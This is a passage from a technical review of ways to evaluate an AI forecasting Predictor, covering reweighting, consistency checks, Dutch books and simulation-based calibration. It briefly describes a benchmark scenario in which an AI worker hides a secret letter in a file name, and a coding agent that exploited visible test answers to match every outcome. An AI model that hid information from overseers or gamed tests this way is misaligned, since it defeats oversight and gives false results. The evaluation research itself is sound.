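Igoe and colleagues then trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. The model stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Transfer was weakest in human genetics, where the model achieved only 26% of the Brier improvement that training on all three areas would have given. The calibration result is limited evidence of transfer, because half the hypotheses in every area were true. A model that had learned to centre its probabilities on 0.5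 would stay calibrated on average even if it could not tell true hypotheses from false ones in the new area. In a field where only 5% of hypotheses are true, that model's probabilities would be far too high.

### What reweighting can guarantee

Some changes in the questions are possible to correct for exactly. Suppose an evaluator has tested a system on 900 questions about the next month, with a Brier score of 0.10, and 100 questions about the next year, with a score of 0.22. The average is 0.112. If users ask equal numbers of both kinds, the evaluator can give each question a weight:

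weight = share of that kind among users' questions ÷ share of that kind in the test

The monthly questions get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and the yearly ones get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. Users should expect the weighted Brier score, which is 0.16. Developers can use the same weights when they fit a correction curve.

Putting so much weight on 100 questions makes the estimate less precise, only about as reliable as one from 360 equally weighted questions. The usual formula for this effective number is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If users asked almost entirely about the next year, the effective number would fall to about 100.

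The evaluator has to estimate the weights for free-text questions, because they don't divide neatly into two kinds. One way is to train a classifier to tell users' questions from test questions. If the classifier gives a question a 75% chance of coming from the users, and the two samples are the same size, the weight is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. When the classifier can nearly always tell the samples apart, the weights become enormous, which is a sign that results on the old test provide little evidence about performance on the new questions.

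The guarantee requires that every kind of question users ask appeared in the test, and that questions of each kind are as likely to be true as they were then. Multicalibration can extend the result to many populations at once, but only for changes that its groups capture. If the test had no questions about the next decade, reweighting cannot make up for their absence. The cyclone model trained without any strong tropical storms had the same problem.

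The condition that the chances haven't changed is harder to check. An evaluator doesn't need any answers to see that users have started asking about a new subject. But if a new law changes how often companies recall their products, the questions may look exactly as they did before. The evaluator can then detect the change only from new outcomes, which questions that never resolve don't provide.

No method can guarantee accurate forecasts under every possible change in the questions. Two worlds could agree on every question asked so far, while all statements of some new kind are true in one and false in the other. A Predictor trained on the old questions will give each new statement the same probability q in both worlds, so its error will be 1 − q in one and q in the other, and at least one of those errors must be 0.5 or more. Ruling out one of the worlds requires an assumption about how the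 new questions relate to the old ones. In the scientist AI, that assumption would come from the prior over causal models, and a good record on familiar questions can't confirm that it holds for unfamiliar ones.

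## Consistency between answers to related questions

An evaluator can look for mistakes in a Predictor's probabilities on any subject, including subjects with no track record, by asking related questions and comparing the answers. For example, if a Predictor gives a probability of 0.6 to rain in Montreal on New Year's Day 2030 and 0.6 to no rain, we know without waiting for the outcome that it has made a mistake, because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

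These checks can also give a minimum for the computation error without anyone having to compute the target posterior, P_n. P_n obeys the rules of probability exactly, so its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1. Since Q's add up to 1.2, at least one of them must differ from P_n's by 0.1 or more. A record of outcomes can't provide this minimum because it measures only the total error, Q − P*.

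### How incoherent probabilities lose money

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and treats these probabilities as fair prices. It will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If both probabilities were 0.4, the forecaster would sell the two tickets for 0.80 and pay out 1, again losing 0.20.

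A set of bets that guarantees a loss is known as a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives the general formula. If the forecaster gives statement j a probability of q_j and takes a stake of s_j in it (negative for selling), its total payoff is

Σ s_j × (outcome_j − q_j)

where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A Dutch book exists if someone can choose stakes that make this total negative in every possible world. With stakes of 1 in the example, the total is (1 − 0.6) + (0 − 0.6) = −0.2, rain or shine.

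Incoherence also reduces accuracy. The squared errors of the two 0.6 forecasts add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the weather, while those of two 0.5 forecasts add up to 0.50. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever the outcome.

The existence of a Dutch book doesn't show how serious the incoherence is. Multiplying the stakes by 1,000 turns a loss of 0.20 into 200, and probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 for two mutually exclusive outcomes are just as exploitable in principle as 0.9 and 0.9. Researchers therefore have to limit or standardise the bets, a practice that *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces to Schervish and colleagues in 2002. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed the largest guaranteed profit against language models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. Incoherence was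 greater when the events had richer logical relationships, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it about tenfold.

### The main checks

In the table, A and B are statements, and the last column gives invented answers that break each rule.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Q(A) + Q(not A) = 1 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Paraphrase or translation | Q(A) = Q(A reworded) | 0.3 in English, 0.4 in French |
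| Entailment | Q(A) ≤ Q(B) if A implies B | 0.3 for heavy rain, 0.2 for any rain |
| Contradiction | Q(A) + Q(B) ≤ 1 if they can't both be true | 0.7 for a dry day, 0.5 for heavy rain |
| Conjunction | Q(A) + Q(B) − 1 ≤ Q(A and B) ≤ the smaller of Q(A) and Q(B) | 0.7 and 0.8, but 0.4 for both together |
| Conditioning | Q(A) × Q(B given A) = Q(A and B) | 0.5 and 0.4, but 0.3 for both together |
| Total probability | Q(A) = Q(B) × Q(A given B) + Q(not B) × Q(A given not B) | B: 0.5; A given B: 0.8; A given not B: 0.2; but A: 0.7 |

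A guardrail could use the entailment check. Suppose Q gives a 0.01 chance that an action will injure someone, but a 0.03 chance that it will injure someone by releasing chlorine. If the threshold is 0.02, a guardrail that used only the first answer would allow the action. An operator who asked both questions would have a reason to stop it for review, even without knowing which answer is wrong.

Paraphrases are a weaker test of computation error than formal negations. In Bengio and colleagues' mathematical model, two differently worded sentences are separate variables, so even P_n must learn from the data that they mean the same thing.

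### Pricing violations as arbitrage

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such checks for systems whose answers people can't grade. They found that GPT-4 forecast sports records that would improve and then get worse, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, a post about the work, describes similar failures in the chess engine Leela. One test used positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board should not change who is winning. Leela plays far better than any human, so a failed check proves that a system has made an error but not that it is worse than the alternatives.

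*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) proposes a common unit for different kinds of violation. On the negation check, 0.5 and 0.6 miss a sum of 1 by the same amount as 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair seems worse because 0.01 is a very confident claim. The paper defines the size of a violation as the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by moving the forecaster's probabilities to new values. Moving a probability from q to p earns the trader ln p − ln q if the statement is true and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it is false.

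If the forecasts are 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, the trader moves both to 0.5. If it rains, the trader loses 0.182 on the first and gains 0.223 on the second, for a profit of 0.041. The profit is the same if it stays dry. The guaranteed profit is about 0.010 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues use the 0.010 figure as their threshold for a failed check. Their second measure compares each violation with the random error of a forecaster who simulates the world many times and counts how often the event occurs.

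They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used 1,000 of the questions a language model wrote from news articles. GPT-4o then turned these into sets of related questions. For example, it combined a question about a US law on AI in energy management with one about a Canadian AI policy to ask whether both would happen before 2028. To avoid absurd combinations, a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other. Another model call rejected sets that didn't have the intended logical structure. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets, taking each question separately.

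Violations were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a strong reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the sets built from forecasting sites. Less consistent forecasters generally had worse Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The table shows the correlation between each arbitrage score and the Brier score.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.92 | 0.71 |
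| Conditioning, two steps | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

This is moderate evidence that consistency can help an evaluator choose between forecasters before the outcomes are known. But better models tend to do better at everything, and error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The forecasters were all variants of eight models, so the correlations are imprecise, and the highest of the ten is probably partly due to luck. Paleka and colleagues have released 3,000 more sets of questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether the relationship holds over longer periods.

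A forecaster that knows nothing and always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, conjunction and total probability. It fails both conditioning checks and the one that splits "A or B" into "A" and "B but not A". On the news questions, those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy, so an evaluator should probably give them more weight than negation.

### Averaging over an unstated cause

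If its training works, the scientist AI's direct answers will match its averages over the Explainer's intermediate statements. Bengio and colleagues expect the direct answers to be less coherent and introduce the averaging partly to correct this. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether direct answers and averages already agree in seven current language models without this training.

In one task, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The model isn't told which kind the *Vigoum Gazette* is and has to infer it from the *Gazette*'s track record and the other reports. The exact answer is that the *Gazette* has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The *Gazette* reported that the plant would stay open, so the chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The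 overall chance is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared the model's direct answer with the average implied by its other answers. Potash measured the gap in log-odds. If a model answered 0.35 directly but its other answers implied 0.307, the gap would be about 0.20.

Other tasks asked models to diagnose a machine fault from an inspection log and judge claims with several linked parts, with invented names so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Some versions gave every number, and others used words such as "usually". Every question had an exact answer, so Potash could measure accuracy separately from coherence.

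| Model | Average gap, percentage points | Average gap, log-odds | Persistent part, log-odds | Error when gap ≤ 0.1 | Error when gap > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
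| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

To estimate the persistent part of the gap, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Averaging over several wordings reduces a gap that scatters around zero as the wording changes, but doesn't remove one that remains under every wording. Potash averaged each question's gap over the three wordings, squared the result, and averaged the squares over all questions. Subtracting a third of the variance between wordings removes the remaining noise, and the square root gives the figure in the table. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but much more of Gemini's was persistent. DeepSeek's persistent part is larger than its average gap because its gap was close to zero on most questions and large on a few. The evidence for a persistent gap was statistically clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek,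 Gemini and Haiku.

The models were nearly coherent on simple tasks that gave every number. The largest gaps came from linked claims described in words, where the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. When rewording a question made a model reason longer, its answers were no more coherent.

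Within every model, answers were less accurate when the gap was large. This is partly because the gap can't exceed the sum of the direct answer's error and the average's error, so a gap of 0.5 means that at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. A user can treat a large gap as a warning without knowing the truth, but the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku. Over all questions, the average was closer less than half the time for every model, so averaging over causes doesn't reliably improve a model that hasn't had the scientist AI's training.

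Potash's most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average error of 0.34, about four times its average gap, so its inconsistency greatly understated its error. Some of that error comes from the wording, since a model can reasonably read "usually" as a different number from the one Potash intended. The main comparison used only 90 items, and the models had different reasoning settings. Potash also supplied the unstated cause, whereas the Explainer would have to generate relevant causes itself, which is probably harder.

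### The same event in different question forms

Like the proposed Predictor, Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev on 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For example, one sentence might support another, contradict it, or do neither. They asked ten questions about each item, such as whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and which of the three applied.

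The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. When asked about each of the three labels separately, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. Since exactly one label applies to each item, the average answer to "Is the label X?" should be 1/3, but Jev's was 0.380. Li and colleagues could therefore detect a calibration error without knowing the correct label for any item.

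Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, in two ways. When they took the probability of "yes" from the model's first output token, it missed the negation rule by 0.293 on average and rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the average miss was 0.122, and its errors tended towards accepting both. Testing only one way of getting a probability from a model may therefore reveal little about the others. They did not check paraphrases separately, so some of the apparent trouble with negation may be a general sensitivity to wording.

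### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule also determines how much a probability should move when evidence arrives. For two rival answers c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, the change in their log-odds should be

log [P(x given c₁) ÷ P(x given c₂)]

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared this expected change with the actual change in 6,460 cases per model. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two. The coefficient was positive for every model and generally rose with model size, reaching 0.743 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fluri and colleagues had found no such improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Imran and colleagues suspect is because the two studies measured consistency differently.

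The correlation can be high even when the error is large, because it doesn't depend on scale. A model that always changed its log-odds by half the correct amount would score 1. All the models changed theirs too little, and the Qwen model's changes were typically about 48% of the correct size. If two answers start equally likely and the evidence is three times as probable under the first, that answer's probability should rise to 75%. A model that makes 48% of the correct change in log-odds would raise it only to about 63%. The study covered only small models without instruction training and used the probabilities of word strings as a stand-in for beliefs, so current systems may behave differently.

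### Whether "X is true" means that X is true

The scientist AI's design depends on the Predictor distinguishing a claim from a report of the claim. Bengio and colleagues propose testing this with minimal pairs, statements that differ in one respect. "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward" should get a probability near 1, and "The Earth constantly accelerates upward" should get one near 0. If both probabilities were high, the Predictor might be treating a factual question as a question about what people say.

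Other proposed tests use paraphrases, translations, entailments and contradictions, as well as factual questions about subjects that the training data covers mostly through people's claims. Evaluators could also check whether the statements the Explainer proposes include facts about the world or only more reports of what people claim. So far these are suggestions, with no pass marks or results.

No rule of probability links the two answers in a minimal pair, unlike in the other checks. A probability of 0.99 can be right for both a true claim and the report of it, so the evaluator has to know whether the claim is true. The most informative pairs use false claims that many people repeat. Where nobody knows the truth, a Predictor that reported what its evaluators believe could still give consistent answers.

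### Coherent answers can all be wrong

Consistency checks can reveal computation error but not model error, because the exact posterior passes every check based on the rules of probability, no matter how poor its prior. In the Montreal example, the probability of rain under P_n was 0.073, when the true chance was 0.12. Its probability of no rain was 0.927, so P_n would pass the negation check, as well as any check on conditional questions.

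Consistency checks also become weaker evidence once developers train on them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaces its answers with the ones the imaginary trader would choose. This improved consistency on the checks used for the correction, but it didn't reliably improve the forecaster's accuracy or its consistency on other checks. A correlation between consistency and accuracy found in models that weren't trained to be consistent may therefore disappear once developers train for consistency.

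Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) warn in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that moving forecasts to the nearest consistent values can reduce accuracy. One way this can happen is that the total error falls while the error on the question people care about rises. Suppose a model gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each, and both are changed to 0.5. If it rains, the total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.50, but the error of the rain forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a second model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind them. It reduced inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 9.3% on ForecastBench, so a correction that uses the reasoning as well as the probabilities can improve both consistency and accuracy.

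Training for better predictions can also improve consistency, but unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced a small Qwen model's arbitrage violations by 15% overall and by 75% on the conjunction check, but made its negation errors worse.

The scientist AI can't avoid this problem entirely, because its training works partly by removing inconsistencies. Evaluators could keep some kinds of checks out of training altogether, for example by using translations only for testing. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary look for questions on which the system will contradict itself, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* puts such an adversary into training. An evaluator would then need a separate adversary that the system hadn't trained against. Even if that adversary found no contradictions, the Predictor's probabilities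 might be coherent but far from P_n.

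## Testing posterior approximations on simulated data

An evaluator can measure computation error directly in an artificial world simple enough to have a known posterior. In the Montreal example, the exact probability of the dry model was about 0.85, so a Predictor that gave 0.70 from the same prior and data would have a computation error of −0.15.

Researchers can't calculate the exact posterior for most useful models, but they can usually simulate data from those models. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) shows that simulated data is enough to test a posterior approximation. Its procedure, simulation-based calibration (SBC), refines a 2006 method by Cook, Gelman and Rubin.

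### Ranking the true value

Suppose an unknown quantity θ has the prior N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An instrument measures θ once, with a normally distributed error of variance 1. If the reading is y, the exact posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, which is a standard deviation of about 0.71. The program under test is a sampler, which draws random values from its approximation to this posterior. One round of SBC has four steps:

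1. Draw a true value from the prior, say θ = 0.8.
2. Simulate a reading from it, say y = 1.4.
3. Give the sampler only the reading and have it draw several values, say −0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6.
4. Record the rank of the true value, which is the number of draws below it. Here the rank is 2.

With four draws, the rank can be anything from 0 to 4, and over many rounds each rank should come up 20% of the time if the sampler is correct. Given the reading, the true value is a random draw from the exact posterior. A correct sampler's four draws come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to take any position among them. Weather services' rank histograms use the same logic, with observed weather in place of a simulated truth.

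The evaluator needs many rounds because a single one can mislead. Talts and colleagues consider a true value of 0 and an unusually high reading of 2.1. The exact posterior has a mean of 1.05, about 1.5 standard deviations from the truth, so it looks poor. A faulty program that set both variances to 10 would appear to do better, because its posterior would have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.24.

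The table shows how often the true value's rank falls in each fifth of the possible ranks, for samplers that make many draws per round.

| What the sampler draws from | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Right centre, half the standard deviation | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% |
| Right centre, twice the standard deviation | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% |
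| Centre too high by half a standard deviation | 37% | 23% | 18% | 14% | 9% |
| The prior | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

As with weather ensembles, an approximation that is too narrow gives a U-shaped histogram. One that is too wide gives a hump in the middle, and one that is too high shifts the ranks lower. A developer can use the shape to decide what kind of error to look for.

Using this test, Talts and colleagues found that variational inference, a fast approximation method, gave badly biased slopes in a simple linear regression, while a slower standard method passed. They also tested INLA, another fast method, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. With 1,000 simulated datasets, the histogram looked acceptable, but a plot of cumulative frequencies showed a slight bias. They considered INLA a good approximation for Kenya, where national prevalence was about 5.4%, but inappropriate for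 a country with a prevalence of 0.1%, where most samples would contain no cases. This matters for a guardrail because an approximation that works for common events may fail for rare ones.

### A sampler that ignores the data

The last row of the table shows a serious gap in the basic test. A sampler that ignores the reading and always draws from the prior produces a flat histogram, because the evaluator drew the true values from that same prior. Similarly, a forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated.

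Its errors cancel across readings. The true value is in the upper half of the prior 75% of the time when the reading is above zero, but only 25% of the time when it is below zero. The evaluator could detect the problem by making separate histograms for high and low readings, but each would contain fewer rounds, and checking many subsets produces false alarms.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that SBC can detect a sampler that ignores the data if the evaluator ranks a quantity that depends on the data as well as on θ. Many researchers had believed that SBC could never do this. The paper recommends ranking the likelihood, which is how probable the simulated data are under a given value of θ. In the example, the likelihood is higher the closer θ is to the reading. The true value is closer to the reading than a draw from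 the exact posterior half the time, but closer than a draw from the prior about 70% of the time. The likelihood ranks of a sampler that ignores the data therefore cluster at one end.

In Modrák and colleagues' example with two unknown quantities and three observations, the likelihood was enough to detect such a sampler within a few simulations. Detecting a sampler that ignored only one of the three observations took about 20 simulations. When a sampler ignored one of 20 observations, the discrepancy in the overall likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations, because the resulting posterior was nearly correct. Checking the likelihood of just the ignored observation revealed the error much sooner.

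Modrák and colleagues also prove that for every incorrect posterior, some data-dependent quantity fails the test. Their quantity is the ratio of the correct posterior density to the approximate one, so computing it requires already knowing the correct posterior. In practice, the evaluator has to guess where errors might be. In one program adapted from a user forum, a single wrong exponent biased the results too slightly to be noticed by informal inspection. SBC detected the error, but it took many more simulations with the likelihood as the test quantity than with a quantity based on the prior.

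### Coverage with several unknowns

A flat SBC histogram means that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, 50% intervals 50% of the time, and so on. The 90% intervals from the sampler with half the correct standard deviation contain the true value only 59% of the time.

Checking each unknown separately can miss errors in the relationships between them. Modrák and colleagues tested a sampler that drew each of two quantities from its correct posterior but treated them as independent when they were strongly correlated. The sampler passed when each quantity was checked alone, but failed when the check used their sum, their difference or the likelihood.

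Lemos and colleagues (2023) designed a coverage test that checks all the unknowns together and needs only draws from the approximation. In each round, the evaluator picks a reference point and computes the share of the sampler's draws that are closer to it than the true values are. Over many rounds, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They prove that an approximation is correct if it passes for every way of choosing the reference point. But if the evaluator picks the points without looking at the simulated data, a sampler that returns the prior passes this test too. In the one-reading example, using the reading as the reference point gives the same comparison as the likelihood, and the prior-returning sampler fails.

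All these tests check calibration on average over the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian inference is not generally calibrated for any single true value. In the example, the exact 90% interval contains the truth about 98% of the time when θ is 0 but only about 63% of the time when θ is 2, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. An evaluator who simulated only worlds containing some rare hazard would find that even the exact posterior underestimated it. Selecting rounds by their simulated data instead of their true parameter values avoids this problem.

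### Testing the posterior for one particular dataset

Good average results over the prior can hide errors that matter for the observed data. A sampler's estimates might be too high in one region and too low in another, or wrong only in a small region that few simulations reach. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) address this by drawing the parameters for the simulations from the posterior given the observed data instead of from the prior.

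Suppose the real reading is 2, so the exact posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/2. The evaluator has the sampler draw a value of θ from its approximation to this posterior, then simulates a second reading y from that value. The sampler then draws from its posterior given both readings, which should have mean (2 + y)/3 and variance 1/3. The evaluator ranks the original value among these new draws and repeats this many times. If both approximations are correct, the ranks are uniform.

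Säilynoja and colleagues applied posterior SBC to a model with 50 groups of five observations each, and it detected a problem that ordinary SBC did not detect even with many simulations. In a model based on differential equations, ordinary SBC detected errors that disappeared once the model had been conditioned on the observed data, so they would not have affected the user.

Posterior SBC suits the Predictor because its target, P_n, is also conditional on one fixed dataset. Ordinary SBC would require retraining the network on every simulated dataset. In posterior SBC, an evaluator could use Q's probabilities to simulate whether a hypothesis is true and what new evidence would follow. The evaluator could then supply that evidence as context and query the hypothesis's probability again.

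In posterior SBC, the approximation being tested also generates the parameter values treated as true. Säilynoja and colleagues think a biased approximation is very unlikely to stay consistent as more data arrive, but a program that ignored the real reading would. It would draw θ from the prior, use the second reading correctly, and get uniform ranks, even with the likelihood as the test quantity. Similarly, a Predictor that had learned nothing from half of its dataset could still pass. Posterior SBC therefore complements ordinary SBC but can't replace it.

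### Overconfident neural approximations

Many scientists now train neural networks on simulated pairs of parameters and data to approximate posteriors. A trained network can return an approximate posterior for a new dataset almost immediately. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) therefore takes little compute, since each round only requires running the same network once more.

Hermans and colleagues (2022) measured the coverage of the main neural methods and some older simulation-based ones. They found that every type of method could produce overconfident posteriors, whose intervals contained the truth less often than they should. Combining several separately trained networks made the results more reliable.

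Later methods change the training to discourage overconfident posteriors. Delaunoy and colleagues (2022) added a condition that tends to widen the posterior when the network has trained on few simulations, without changing what it would learn from unlimited simulations. Falkiewicz and colleagues (2023) added a penalty for poor coverage. A posterior can have good coverage and still be needlessly wide, so an evaluator should also compare proper scores.

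### Language models and exactly known probabilities

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built three simulated worlds in which language models read short memos and estimate the probability of an outcome. The worlds cover peer review, corporate default, and an AI worker that might leak a secret letter by hiding it in a file name. Each memo leaves out some of the information that determines the outcome, so the outcome is uncertain, but its exact probability given the memo is known.

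The probability of a leak can be calculated by hand. Half the time, the worker inserts the secret letter at a fixed position in a random 16-letter identifier, and otherwise leaves the identifier alone. Suppose the memo reveals only that the secret is one of eight letters, and the letter at that position is among them. This match is certain if the worker leaked the secret, and occurs by chance with probability 8/26 if not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the worker leaked the secret is 1 ÷ (1 + 8/26), or about 0.76.

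The models aren't given the rule and have to infer it from example memos with known outcomes. Dai and colleagues score each answer against the exact probability rather than the actual outcome, so luck in the outcomes doesn't affect the score. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much worse the answer's expected log score is than that of the exact probability. A perfect answer scores 0, and an answer of 0.5 when the exact probability is 0.86 would score about 0.29.

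Sixteen models each received 25 examples. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. In a separate peer-review test, going from no examples to 50 improved Jev's divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. Always forecasting a 24% chance of acceptance, the overall rate, would give a divergence of about 0.36, according to a calculation from the benchmark's published figures. Luna with 50 examples did worse than this forecast, which ignores the memos, though Luna's results varied considerably between sets of questions.

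Exact probabilities can also expose cheating. Dai and colleagues let a coding agent see the test answers while it wrote a program to predict defaults. One program matched 100% of the recorded outcomes, although the best possible expected accuracy was 97.5%. When scored against the exact probabilities, the program was 96.1% accurate.

ProbabilityBench removes chance from the score, but it doesn't isolate computation error. Its exact probabilities are calculated from the true rule, which 25 examples can't fully reveal, so even an ideal Bayesian reasoner would usually score above 0. Isolating computation error would require a stated prior over possible rules and the exact posterior given the same examples.

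*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) comes closer to this. Dixon simulated 520 cases with exact posteriors over three possible states and tested two small, older OpenAI models. He added up the probabilities that a model assigned to phrases with the same meaning, rather than asking it for a number. He used 240 cases to fit a correction from these totals to the exact posteriors, and tested it on 100 new cases. The average Jensen–Shannon error, which is 0 when two distributions match, was about 0.04 for both models.

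Before the correction, the spread of the phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with the uncertainty of the exact posterior. Afterward, the correlation was 0.74. So the models' outputs contained useful information about the posterior, but a user couldn't read the uncertainty directly from them. The correction also needed hundreds of exact posteriors, which nobody has for most real questions. And no correction would work if the outputs contained too little information. As Dixon explains in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), if two different posteriors produce the same phrase probabilities, no amount of data can distinguish them.

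Asking the same question repeatedly would have helped little, because variation between repeats accounted for less than 2% of the squared error. Reordering the prompt changed the answer more often than paraphrasing it did. With ordinary paraphrases, the answer stayed within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. These figures fell to 71% and 81% when the evidence came before the definitions of the states, even though the information was the same.

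### When real data differ from the simulations

Talts et al. and Modrák et al. both stress that SBC can't show whether the model describes the real world. Suppose the model assumes that the instrument's errors have a standard deviation of 1, but it is really 2. A sampler that computes the model's posterior exactly still passes every test in simulation, but on real measurements its 90% intervals contain the truth only about 70% of the time, entirely because the model is wrong.

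Real data can also increase a neural network's computation error. A network trained and tested on simulated readings between −4 and 4 might return a posterior far from the exact one for a reading of 9, even if the exact posterior is easy to calculate. Passing the tests provides no evidence that the network is accurate on such inputs. An evaluator can at least check whether the real data resemble the simulated data before relying on the result.

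The same problem would affect tests of the Predictor in artificial worlds. People can calculate exact posteriors only for worlds with a limited set of causes and clear rules, which are far simpler than what P_n has to cover. An evaluator could gradually enlarge the worlds and measure how fast the computation error grows. Extending that trend to questions about a new toxin would still be a guess, because nobody could calculate the exact posterior to check it.

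## Overconfidence when every candidate model is wrong

In a simulation, one of the candidate models is always true, because it generated the data. On real data, every candidate may be wrong, which is called misspecification. Bayes' rule still gives the candidates probabilities that add up to 1, and with enough data one candidate usually gets nearly all the probability.

In general, this is the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that ProbabilityBench used to score answers. For the true distribution P* and a candidate f, the divergence is

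D(P*, f) = Σ P*(x) × ln [P*(x) ÷ f(x)]

where the sum covers every possible value of a record x. This is the log score that the candidate loses to the truth, on average per record. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces the result to Berk (1966) and to Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), who needed some technical conditions. Each record changes the log-odds between two candidates by the difference in their log scores. If one candidate is closer to the truth by 0.01, its log-odds therefore grow by about 100 over 10,000 records.

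The closest candidate can still be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose one record in a million concerns a hazard, half of those records report harm, and all other records are tosses of a fair coin. Candidate A is exactly right about the coin but gives harm a probability of 0.01, while B is exactly right about the hazard but gives heads a probability of 0.502. A's divergence is about 0.0000016 and B's is 0.000008, so the posterior will settle on A, which underestimates the probability of harm by a factor of 50.

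### A fair coin and two biased models

Now suppose that a coin is fair, but one candidate gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6. Both have a divergence of about 0.020, so neither is closer to the truth. If each starts with a probability of one half, the log-odds in favour of the 0.6 model are

(heads − tails) × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405 × (heads − tails)

Each head adds 0.405 to the log-odds in favour of the 0.6 model, and each tail subtracts 0.405. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, the square root of the number of tosses. With 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, the log-odds are about 40.5, or odds of about 400 quadrillion to one in favour of the 0.6 model. If the counts were reversed, the odds would favour the 0.4 model by the same amount. As the tosses continue, the fraction of heads gets closer to one half, but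 the posterior depends on the difference in counts, which tends to grow.

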